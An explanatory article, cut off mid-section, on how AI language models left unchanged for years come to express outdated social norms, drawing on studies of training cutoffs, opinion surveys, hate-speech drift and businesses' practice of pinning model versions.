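# Outdated social norms in AI models that stay in use for years without updates

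## How a model in use comes to hold outdated norms

Normative staleness occurs when an AI model's outputs follow social norms that its users' community has since changed. It happens because a model's training ends on a particular date, while people keep revising what they expect of one another. The most exposed systems are those that stay in service for years: business software that depends on one version of a model, medical and other regulated products, models inside cars and household devices, and models that anyone can download and keep.

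### Weights, training data and the cutoff

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing tools, computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine how it behaves. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the model, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to give the words that actually came next a higher probability. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again, typically using example conversations and judgments about which of two answers is better. Anthropic says it pretrained its September 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on large and varied datasets, then post-trained it towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

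A model can pick up norms from the web text used in pretraining, through how people write about families, jobs or neighbours, and from post-training, through the judgments of the people who rate answers or draft the principles. Its norms therefore come from at least two periods, when the text was written and when those judgments were made. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the values that models express during post-training and found that the choice of training algorithm changed the resulting values even when the preference data stayed the same.

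Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. A model's age since cutoff is the time between that date and the day of use. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the company released that model on June 9, 2026 and will not retire it before June 9, 2027. Its age since cutoff was therefore about five months at release and will be about seventeen months on its earliest possible retirement date.

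Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A user who corrects an assistant changes only the text of that conversation, or perhaps a stored note that the software adds to later ones. A developer could keep training a model after release, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, point out that this is often impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", where new training damages abilities the model already had. Major updates are therefore rare, and most models stay unchanged until a successor comes out.

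Software around a model can also fetch current web pages and insert them before the question. This works well for news, but less well when nothing in the question shows that the answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues note this weakness even in models with access to search. Questions about norms are probably often like this, since someone who wants help with the tone of a letter has no reason to ask for the latest information on tone.

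### The effective cutoff

The published date can also be wrong for a given topic. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define the effective cutoff of a model, for some resource such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gave high probability to the words of a text and high when the text was unexpected:

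$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it. The team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, computed the average perplexity for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

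The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019, although their training data included a copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up many old copies of pages, and software meant to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Models built on a different dataset, the Pile, matched their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020 because the makers of the Pile had deliberately included that copy three times. The team could check these results only where the training data was public. Marone told Ai2, the research institute behind the open model Olmo, that they had also tried the method on closed models but could not verify what they found (*Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, 2025).

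A single model may have several cutoffs of this kind. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. They suggest that the model had one round of pretraining on text up to early 2023 and less text from after that, though refusals to answer make the scores harder to interpret. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable alternative. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cutoff as September 2021, while its developer, OpenAI, gives July 2024 and the test indicated September 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no public cutoff date, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026).

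These findings concern documents and events, not norms, so the RedPajama result does not prove that those models express the norms of 2019. But if most of the text on a subject is old, the norms in that text are old too, and a recent cutoff gives less assurance of current norms than it seems to.

### What counts as an outdated norm

A norm is a community's shared expectation about how people should act, speak or be treated. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes norms, which are rules of behaviour for particular contexts, from values, the broader ideals people strive for. It describes both as "dynamic equilibria" that shift as people interact. Its example is remote work, which many employers once saw as unprofessional but many industries now accept. A model trained mostly on pre-pandemic text could keep reproducing the older view.

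A tenant who works from home might ask a housing-advice chatbot to write an application letter for a flat. If the underlying model dates from before working from home became widely accepted, the draft may leave out her working arrangements or half apologise for them, as if any landlord would see them as a sign of unsteady employment. Every statement in the letter could be true, but the expectation behind it would be out of date, a problem called normative staleness.

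An outdated norm is harder to notice and prove than an outdated fact, because norms have no official register. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The answer relied on older, laxer American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. Someone can confirm this kind of factual error by looking up the correct answer.

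Staleness also differs from bias that was there on release day. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, describe a hiring system that learns from past recruitment in industries dominated by men and then favours male candidates, even without gender among its inputs. Nothing has to change after release for this to be a fault. The two can of course occur together, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let $m$ be the position that a model's outputs express, $n(t_0)$ the community's position at the cutoff and $n(t)$ its position today. The normative gap is then

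$$m - n(t) = [m - n(t_0)] + [n(t_0) - n(t)]$$

where $m - n(t_0)$ is the mismatch that already existed at the cutoff and $n(t_0) - n(t)$ is the change since. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 40% of a community saw nothing odd in a tenant working from home at the cutoff, that 60% see nothing odd in it now, and that the model's outputs would fit a community where the share is 35%. The gap is 25 points, and only 20 of them are due to the passage of time.

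*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared model answers with human answers to security surveys from several years. Agreement was about as low for the years before the models' training cutoffs as for the years after, so newer training data alone is unlikely to fix a mismatch like this.

### The worry in 2021

Three publications from 2021 set out most of the argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) observed in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that social movements deliberately change language to unsettle dominant accounts. They argued that technology that relies on language models risks "value-lock", in which the technology "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Their evidence came from research on Wikipedia during the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement, when editors covered new shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly,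 and also went back to write and revise articles on earlier cases. The accepted account of an event can therefore change long after the event, so a frozen model may have the older framing even of events well before its cutoff.

People who propose regular retraining tend to overlook a caveat from Bender, Gebru and colleagues that movements the media ignore hardly reach the training data, however recent it is. They also thought retraining was probably too expensive for even large companies to do often enough. That part of the argument is now dated. Anthropic lists a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so however much training separated the two, newer data now reaches new models within months. Older models that people keep using are the harder problem. Bender, Gebru and colleagues showed that the text had changed, but they did not test whether a model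 from before the change gave outdated answers after it.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) broadened this idea in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They wrote that training can fix a model to the norms of one community at one moment, and that somebody must keep updating the model unless it is meant to represent that time and place. They gave the example of doctors and lawyers, who were once called "he" by default and are now called "he", "she" or "they". They also feared that models left without updates would slow changes in norms, because people pick up phrasing from a model's output, their writing becomes training data, and later models learn the old norm from it.

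Weidinger and colleagues classed the wider category, "exclusionary norms", as an observed risk. But their examples show exclusion at one point in time rather than norms becoming outdated. They cited, for example, software that forces every name into "he" or "she". They also invented a dialogue that defines a family as a married man and woman with children, which already excluded many families when they wrote it. For evidence of decline over time, they relied on an experiment by colleagues at DeepMind.

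Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a second on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years. The first model's perplexity was higher than the second's by 6% on one collection of news, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection, and the difference grew for articles written longer after the 2017 cutoff. Larger models declined in the same way. Performance fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics, which suggests that a single figure for how outdated a model is would be misleading.

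This is good evidence that language models go out of date, but weak evidence about norms. The tests covered word prediction and factual question answering, and much of the difficulty was with new names, such as those of politicians who had recently taken office. Lazaridou and colleagues mention in passing that the model struggled with "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", but difficulty in predicting a movement's name is little evidence of whether a model's advice on harassment would follow the older norm or the newer one. Later studies compared models directly with repeated surveys. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found that four recent models were several years behind the latest surveyed values, and *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that six models presented changing cultures as largely static.

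### One assistant in three forms

How long an outdated norm lasts depends on who can access the model to change it. The housing-advice assistant could exist in three forms that all start with the same weights.

A tenants' association might offer an assistant on its website through a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. The association has tied its software to one snapshot, a dated version that the developer does not change, so that the assistant behaves the same way every week. Only the developer can train the model further. The association can switch to a newer snapshot, supply current documents, or rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every question. A line saying that working from home is ordinary might well fix the assistant's application letters, if somebody at the association has noticed the problem. Tenants can complain or phrase their requests differently.

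A manufacturer might instead build the model into a home device, where it runs without an internet connection. The device gets a new model only if the manufacturer sends an update and the device installs it. If the manufacturer took the model from another developer, it may have to wait for that developer to release a new one. The owner can refuse an update but usually cannot make one. Once the support period ends, the device may keep its last model for as long as it works.

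In its third form, the assistant is an open-weight model that a volunteer at a local advice office has downloaded. She can modify it as far as her skill and equipment allow, including by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. She can also share copies. The developer can publish a better model the following month, but it cannot alter the file on her computer or make her replace it. She is freer to change her model than anyone else in these examples, though she quite possibly has the least time to find out whether she should.

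### Newer norms and disagreement

Norms do not always move from exclusion towards inclusion, although Bender, Gebru and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues wrote with that direction in mind and it fairly describes their examples. Daryani and colleagues recall that several successor states of the Soviet Union turned towards more traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s, and that the spread of liberal values provoked a traditionalist reaction in a number of established democracies. A model from before such a turn would be outdated by definition, yet many people would prefer its answers to those of an up-to-date one. The fact that a model's norms are outdated is therefore not enough to show that it should be updated quickly, because whether a particular change of norm was an improvement has to be argued separately.

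A community also usually has no single current norm to which a model could be updated. Landlords and tenants may disagree about what an applicant should disclose, as may older and younger tenants. Stańczak and colleagues regard such clashes as a healthy sign that people are still questioning their rules. The clashes also make any measurement of a normative gap depend on whose view counts as the current norm. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite research in which men and women judged online sexual harassment quite differently, and conclude that any definition written into software will match some people's views and conflict with others'. They consider keeping an older definition a political choice too.

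## How the gap grows with time

Once researchers have decided whose view counts as the current norm, they can use repeated surveys to measure how far it has moved since a model's cutoff. How much this adds to the normative gap depends on the model's age, how fast the norm moves, and whether it keeps moving in the same direction.

### Age, speed and direction

A model starts to age before anyone can use it. The developer needs months after the cutoff to finish training and testing, and a manufacturer that builds the model into a product may need years more to get that product to its owner. Age since cutoff is therefore a sum of delays:

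$$A = r + i + s$$

Here $r$ is the time from cutoff to release, $i$ the time from release to installation and $s$ the time in service so far. If the model matched its community exactly at the cutoff, the gap consists only of the change since then:

$$G = |n(t) - n(t_0)|$$

where $n$ is again the community's position, here the share of people who hold the norm.

Suppose a norm gains one percentage point of support every year. A hypothetical hosted model comes out nine months after its training cutoff and stays in use for sixteen months. By then it is 25 months past its cutoff and about 2 points behind. A hypothetical car assistant uses a model that also comes out after nine months, but the manufacturer takes another 24 months to put it on the road, and the car then runs for twelve years. By the end, the assistant is 177 months (14.75 years) past its cutoff and about 15 points behind. When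 the buyer collects the car, the assistant is already 33 months past its cutoff, longer than the hosted model at the end of its use.

Regular replacement limits the age of the model people use. If the hosted model's users switch every 16 months to a new model that is 9 months past its cutoff, the age rises from 9 months to 25 and drops back to 9 at each switch. They use nine models over the car's twelve-year life, and the gap never exceeds about 2 points. The car assistant keeps aging for all twelve years if nobody updates it.

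Age and gap come apart when opinion turns round. Let support rise by one point a year for six years after the cutoff, fall at the same rate for six, and then stay put:

| Time since cutoff | Gap if the norm keeps rising | Gap if it rises for six years, then falls for six |
|---|---|---|
| 25 months (hosted model retires) | 2 points | 2 points |
| 6 years | 6 points | 6 points |
| 9 years | 9 points | 3 points |
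| 12 years | 12 points | 0 points |
| 14.75 years (car leaves the road) | 15 points | 0 points |

By year twelve the gap has closed without any update to the assistant. A single update could even have made things worse, because a model updated to match opinion at its peak in year six would be 6 points off by year twelve. Further updates would have corrected that error, so the danger is in updating once and then stopping.

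### How fast norms have moved

One percentage point a year is a reasonable guess for how fast opinion changes on some norms. In May 2001, 40% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable, and in May 2011 56% did. That is an average of 1.6 points a year, though the rise was uneven (38% in 2002, then 44% in 2003) and Gallup changed the question's wording during that period. A model that matched opinion in 2001 would have been 16 points behind after ten years.

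The rise later stalled and then reversed. By 2026 the figure was 62%, the lowest Gallup had recorded since 2016. Support for same-sex marriage was 71% in 2022 and 2023, 68% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. A model that matched American opinion at that peak would now express 6 points more support than the public does. The share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable went from 46% in 2021 to 43% in 2023, 44% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. A model with a 2024 cutoff would be slightly further from current opinion than one with a 2023 cutoff, although a one-point difference is well within the error of a poll like this.

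Some norms move much faster, and even a model with a short service life can fall well behind them. In 2019, 53% of people in Britain thought someone should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate, but by 2022 only 30% did, according to NatCen's *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (2023), a report on the British Social Attitudes survey. At that pace, the hosted model in the example would be about 16 points out of date when it retired, slightly more than the car assistant after almost fifteen years at one point a year.

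National averages can also hide groups whose views are moving apart. Gallup reported in 2025 that support for same-sex marriage had fallen among Republicans in each of the past three years, while it had risen or held steady among Democrats and independents. The gap between an unchanged model and its users could therefore narrow for one group while it widens for another.

These are contested topics that pollsters follow because people argue about them. *ChronoCulture* gives a broader picture. It pairs answers to the same question in the same country from an older and a newer survey, which yields 10,360 pairs from 408 questions and 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. To measure the change within a pair it uses a normalised Wasserstein distance, which for $K$ ordered answers comes to

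$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{new}}(k) - F_{\text{old}}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$ or any answer before it. For a yes-or-no question, $W$ is simply the change in the share who said yes, so 0.10 means ten points.

A quarter of the pairs moved by 0.03 or less, just over half by between 0.03 and 0.10, about 18% by between 0.10 and 0.20, and only 4% by more. The pairs span different lengths of time, so these figures don't measure how fast attitudes changed. A shift of 15 points, like the one in the car example, would be among the largest fifth or so. A model may have a few badly outdated norms among many that have hardly dated.

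Countries also differ in the direction their values move. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries through three or four rounds of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, between about 1999 and 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Only ten countries clearly showed the steady drift of the worked example. Four barely moved, and six moved one way and then back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The other twenty did not clearly fit any of these patterns.

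The form of the answer also affects what a user notices. An assistant asked to draft a letter writes one version, not several in proportion to public opinion. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, a large shift ($W$ is about 0.25), but "very bad" remained the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68.2% of the *ChronoCulture* pairs in which opinion had shifted. If a model's outputs follow the most common view, they may show no sign of age for years and then become outdated fairly suddenly when another view overtakes it.

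### Whether models match opinion at their cutoff

These calculations all assume that the model matched its community's norms at the cutoff. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) offers some support for that assumption. The researchers had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 give a percentage for each possible answer to 75 questions that appear in the fifth, sixth and seventh rounds of the World Values Survey, then compared these with the human percentages. Both models' percentages were closest to those from the latest round. The researchers suggest that this is because the people who rate answers during post-training hold present-day views, and because mobile internet and social media have made recent text more plentiful.

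This comparison covers only countries whose answers the models already matched about as closely as the average of all countries' answers did. It therefore leaves out the countries where a model is furthest from local opinion, such as Egypt and Myanmar for DeepSeek-R1.

Daryani and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 how people in each country would answer ten survey questions, without naming a year. Averaged over countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest survey. But when each country was examined separately, the latest survey was the best match for only 36% of countries with Claude, 42% with GPT and about 57% with Gemini and Qwen. The best-matching survey was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

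Taken at face value, these delays add years to the age of every model. If a model matches opinion as it stood five years before its cutoff, the hosted model in the example ends up about 7 points behind instead of 2, and the car assistant about 20 instead of 15. For models with short service lives, the age of their initial norms would then matter more than when they are retired. The delay might be even longer, because the surveys are old. Germany's latest dates from 2018, years before the cutoff of any model in the test.

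But the figures probably overstate the delay. A model's answers cannot match a survey later than the latest one, so errors can show up as lag but never as a lead, and random errors alone would produce an average lag of some years. Outdated norms also do not explain all of the errors. Most of the countries moved towards secular values and self-expression over the period, so a model that was only out of date would place them too low on both axes. Claude, GPT and Gemini did place countries too close to the traditional end, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them higher on self-expression than the latest survey did.

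*ChronoCulture* has a similar weakness. Its six models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, gave undated answers that were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. Where a question has just two surveys, random guessing would do about as well. A quarter of the attitudes hardly changed, and for those it means very little which survey is closest.

For most attitudes, a model's error on the day of release is probably as large as anything that decades of ageing would add. GPT-5 had the best average score in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which leaves a distance of about 0.14 in the same units as $W$. When they told it to answer as a German would, its distance from German opinion fell to about 0.09. By comparison, nearly four-fifths of the attitudes in *ChronoCulture* changed by less than 0.10 between the oldest and the newest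 survey. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. Even so, someone who finds a gap in an old model cannot assume that age caused it.

The two studies of cultural change also suggest that telling an old model today's date would do little to update its answers. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey improved a model's accuracy by at most 0.009, on a map where the average country sits 0.40 from the centre. In *ChronoCulture*, naming a year moved between 20% and 44% of answers closer to that year's survey, depending on the model, and moved a similar share further away. Where opinion had really changed, a model's answers for the early and late years were usually both closest to the same survey.

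Even when prompted with dates, models understate change. In the ten countries where opinion moved in a clear direction, they reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. In six countries, opinion had reversed direction, and Daryani and colleagues found that the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. The results also differ by subject. For questions about democracy, *ChronoCulture* counts a model as accurate when its answers for both years fall within 0.10 of the surveys. Models met this standard in 71% of cases where opinion was stable and 17% where it had shifted strongly. All these dates fell within the period covered by the training data. Models that use those dates so poorly are unlikely to do better with dates after their cutoff.

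### Evidence from after the cutoff

The surveys in these studies end in 2022 or 2023, before the models' cutoffs, so they can show the gap a model starts with but not whether it grows afterward. No published study appears to have followed one unchanged model for several years and compared its outputs with changing public attitudes. The growth of the gap has not been observed directly but is inferred from two well-supported facts, that a model's weights stay the same and that survey results change.

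The closest observations are about language. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Twitter posts, updated it every three months and kept each version. They measured how well each version predicted words in posts from other quarters, using a variant of perplexity. The version with data up to March 2020 did 2.3% worse on the next quarter's posts than on those from its own quarter, 7.5% worse after a year and 13.7% worse on posts from the end of 2021. Each updated version did 2% to 4% better on its own quarter's posts than the previous version did. As with the car assistant and the regularly replaced model, the error grew steadily without updates, while with them only a small error recurred each quarter. However, the growing error came from difficulty with the words and topics of the pandemic's first two years, so, like DeepMind's 2021 experiment, it is weak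 evidence about norms.

Tests of hate speech detection come closer to measuring outdated norms, because what counts as an insult is itself a norm. "Gammon", once only a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on labelling English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset as respectful or toxic. It scored each year from 2017 to 2022 separately, using the F1 score, which is high only when a model catches most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most of the other models declined too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues think models rely on older associations between words, which have more evidence in the training data.

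GPT-4o's decline on these posts does not show ageing, because they all date from before its October 2023 cutoff. The mix of posts also seems to have changed. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it labelled every post respectful. If so, its scores on the other posts imply that about half the sample was hateful in 2017 and only about 29% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, the F1 score for detecting them falls even if the model has not become any worse. For example, a model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others would score 0.76 on the 2017 mix, the same as GPT-4o, and 0.63 on the 2022 mix. Most of GPT-4o's decline may therefore come from the change in the sample.

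A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning the same, so a model's classification should not change. Six of the 20 models changed their classification on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, with a cutoff of September 2021, changed its classification on 15%, and GPT-4o on 9%. The coinages date from 2020 to 2023, so many of them were probably in some models' training data. A model that stays in use will keep encountering newer words that cannot have been in its training data.

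*Hatevolution* also compared these results with four standard, undated hate-speech tests. Models that ranked high on the standard tests did not rank high on the year-by-year test. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.28 and −0.15, though with so few models the true correlations could easily be zero. Anyone who monitors an unchanged model with the same fixed test will get about the same score every year, however far the norms around it have moved.

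A direct study of ageing would take little effort. An unchanged model's answers to a fixed set of questions stay much the same, so researchers could record them once and compare them with each new survey. For a model with a 2021 cutoff, Gallup's question about changing one's gender already has four later results.

### The "democratic lag"

Arbel, a law professor, argues that the lag matters politically. Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would do or understand, and judges usually have to guess. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes that they consult language models as a rough guide to ordinary people's judgments. Arbel used models to repeat three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models generally reproduced the direction of the human results, but did not reliably reproduce their size.

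Arbel warns of a "democratic lag" in which models reflect past majorities rather than present ones, because their training data freezes norms at one moment. Arbel asks whether a court in 2025 should judge negligence with a model from before the #MeToo movement or the pandemic, and compares the problem to originalism, the doctrine that judges should read a constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. One might add that originalists choose the older meaning and defend their choice, while a court that consults an old model may not know it is applying older norms. Arbel did not test for this lag, since none of the article's three experiments compared models of different ages.

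Arbel suggests three precautions. The first, labelling a model with its cutoff date, would let users allow for later changes, but the date gives only the model's age. To estimate the gap between the model and current opinion, users also need a survey of the norm, and they have to make the correction themselves because models make little use of a date. Arbel also advises against using models on subjects where attitudes are changing quickly. This is sensible where a survey has already picked up the change, but opinion can move a long way between surveys, as it did when British opinion on birth certificates moved 23 points between one NatCen figure and the next. The third precaution, regular retraining, limits how old a model can get.

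*Reading the Room* (2026) is more pessimistic. It assumes that norms shift too fast, and differ too much between communities, for knowledge from pretraining to keep up. This overstates how much national attitudes change, since a quarter of those in *ChronoCulture* barely moved, but it is more convincing for a workplace team or an online group. Because of this premise, *Reading the Room* studies whether models can learn a community's norms during use by observing which behaviour its members punish. If models could do this reliably, an old model might follow new norms without any change to its weights. But it would need to see people enforcing those norms, and a car assistant that answers one driver's questions sees very little of that. *Reading the Room* also points out that even when people do object, it is often unclear which rule they are enforcing.

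Old models also have to be compared with what people would otherwise use. Arbel notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a 25-year-old consumer survey. Even in its last year on the road, the car assistant would be using more recent evidence of public opinion than the Commission did.

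## Why businesses keep using one model version

A business that uses a hosted model can usually switch to a newer version at any time, but many prefer to keep the version they have, often for good reasons. Researchers have closely measured how fast customers switch in one part of the market but have done little to measure it elsewhere.

### How software calls a hosted model

Software reaches a hosted model through an API, an agreed format for requests and replies between programs. When a tenant asks the housing-advice assistant for a letter, the tenants' association's software sends a request to the company that runs the model. The request contains the model's name, the association's standing instructions, the tenant's question and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The company's computers run the weights that match that name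 and return a reply, which the software shows to the tenant or passes to another program. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe this as a form of renting, in which the business trains nothing and pays for the amount of text it sends and receives.

The model name in a request determines which weights produce the reply. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one snapshot, and a business that uses it has pinned its version. An undated name such as gpt-4o is a pointer, which the developer can move to another snapshot without any change to the customer's software. Some pointers move often. OpenAI introduced the pointer chat-latest on May 28, 2026, and had updated the model behind it four times by November 24, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for production, meaning software that customers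 depend on.

A business that uses an undated model name may still get an old model. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed the snapshots behind the company's undated names in June 2025 or later. The name gpt-4o still led to the August 2024 snapshot, although a November 2024 version existed, and gpt-4 led to one from June 2023. A fairly recent snapshot can also have old training data. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023), another forum thread, quotes documentation in which gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a June 2023 snapshot with training data up to September 2021. A business using that name in November 2023 had a model whose training data ended 26 months earlier.

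A model can behave differently under the same name because the software around its weights can change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names stayed the same, but results on images improved, and the company advised customers to rerun their tests.

### Microsoft's three upgrade settings

Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for AI models, lets customers decide in advance how to handle new versions. A customer sets up a deployment, a named connection that its software calls, and chooses one of three settings. Microsoft describes their effects for standard deployments as follows:

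| Setting | When a newer version becomes the default | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic upgrades | Nothing changes | Requests fail until the customer switches by hand |
| Upgrade once a new default is available | The deployment switches | The deployment has normally switched already |
| Upgrade once the current version expires | Nothing changes | The deployment switches to the next available version |

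Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice of a new default model version, and they can return to the previous major version until Microsoft retires it. The company warns that a model's behaviour may change after an upgrade and advises customers to test their applications.

The two automatic settings can leave deployments running models of quite different ages. Suppose a developer releases a version every six months, and each version is nine months past its cutoff at launch and retires 18 months later. A deployment that follows the default is always between 9 and 15 months past its model's cutoff. One that switches only at expiry reaches 27 months before its first switch. If "next available" means the version released just after the expiring one, the replacement is already 21 months past its cutoff and will expire six months later. The software keeps working, but from then on it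 always runs the oldest version still on offer, which is between 21 and 27 months past its cutoff.

*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, recommends choosing an upgrade setting according to risk. High-risk and regulated applications get manual upgrades with explicit certification, important ones upgrade on expiry, and low-risk ones follow the default. This is sensible for reliability, and the law already limits how freely some regulated systems can change. But as a result, the applications with the most serious consequences for people will tend to have the oldest norms.

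### The case for pinning

Pinning a model version makes problems easier to investigate. If a tenant complains about a letter, a housing association can send the same request to the same weights and see whether the fault recurs, allowing for some randomness. Pinning also protects the work that went into the standing instructions, which teams usually develop by trial and error on one version. An audit for discriminatory answers covers only the version in use at the time. If the model changes overnight, a supplier that has promised a client a certain error rate cannot know whether it still meets that promise.

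OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for letting customers pin a model version, saying that a new version might do worse on some tasks even though most measures had improved. A later forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes this explanation. The company's API reference, in a copy on Apidog, classes changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots as compatible changes, which customers should expect. The same instructions could work differently on two GPT-4o snapshots released less than three months apart.

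Much of the research on unexpected changes concerns models that have since been withdrawn or replaced. Kim (2026) reviews some of this research in *When the Model Retires*. Ma, Yang and Kästner argued in 2024 that the usual practice of rerunning old tests after every change stops working with hosted models, because the developer controls the updates, small differences in wording matter, and the same request can produce different replies. Tripathi and colleagues described in 2025 how Tursio had to rework its prompts when it stopped using GPT-4-32k and again when it stopped using GPT-4.5-preview.

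In a more recent analysis that Kim cites, Xu and Wu (2026) found that a model's overall score can hide questions it now answers worse. Suppose a new version fixes eight of the association's hundred test letters and spoils three others. Its score rises by five points, but some tenants get worse letters than before.

Upgrading to current models still requires edits and checks. Nagvekar's sample code from April 2026 sets the temperature to 0.2. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five months later, does not accept a custom temperature, so a business that had copied the code would have to edit its requests before switching. GPT-6.2, from November, handles the instructions field of a request differently. The association would probably use that field to say that working from home is ordinary, so it would have to check that this correction still worked after an upgrade.

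### Pinning the norms as well

No setting lets a business update a model's norms while keeping its output format, because the same weights determine both. The association may have pinned a version only because its letters always fit the template, with the date and salutation in the right place. Pinning that version also preserves its norms, including whether a letter apologises for the tenant's working arrangements.

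Testing before an upgrade, which Nagvekar recommends, may not reveal the problem either. The sample tests in that post score relevance, groundedness (whether an answer keeps to the documents supplied) and content safety. A letter that half apologises for working from home could pass all three. Nagvekar also advises keeping a "golden" dataset of representative requests with clear criteria for passing. If the approved answers came from the old version, a new version that drops the apology will differ from them, and the team may mistake the difference for a fault. The team might then reject the upgrade, or rewrite its instructions until the apology comes back. Nobody appears to have documented such a case, but the possibility is a reason to review the approved answers periodically, as well as the model.

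Many teams don't test much. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or test suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing code. In 94% of cases, programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code instead of a separate settings file, so switching models meant editing the program. Kim estimated that 38% of the changes found were irrelevant, but in a hand-checked subset, the share with the name in the source code was even higher.

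Most of these projects needed little editing. Software that only sent prompts typically needed changes to two files and six added lines. This suggests that programming effort seldom keeps a business on an old version, and that the checking, or the fear of what will change, matters more. Businesses that have fine-tuned a hosted model are an exception. They typically changed 14 files and added nearly 700 lines, because their fine-tuned version depends on the old model and they have to fine-tune the new one. They also have to decide whether the examples they used for fine-tuning still express norms they want to keep.

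### How quickly use moves to newer versions

The most detailed measurements suggest that most customers don't stay on the same hosted model versions year after year, so the models in use don't become more and more outdated. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast a trained model loses commercial value. Its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer, where customers can switch models by changing one piece of text in the request.

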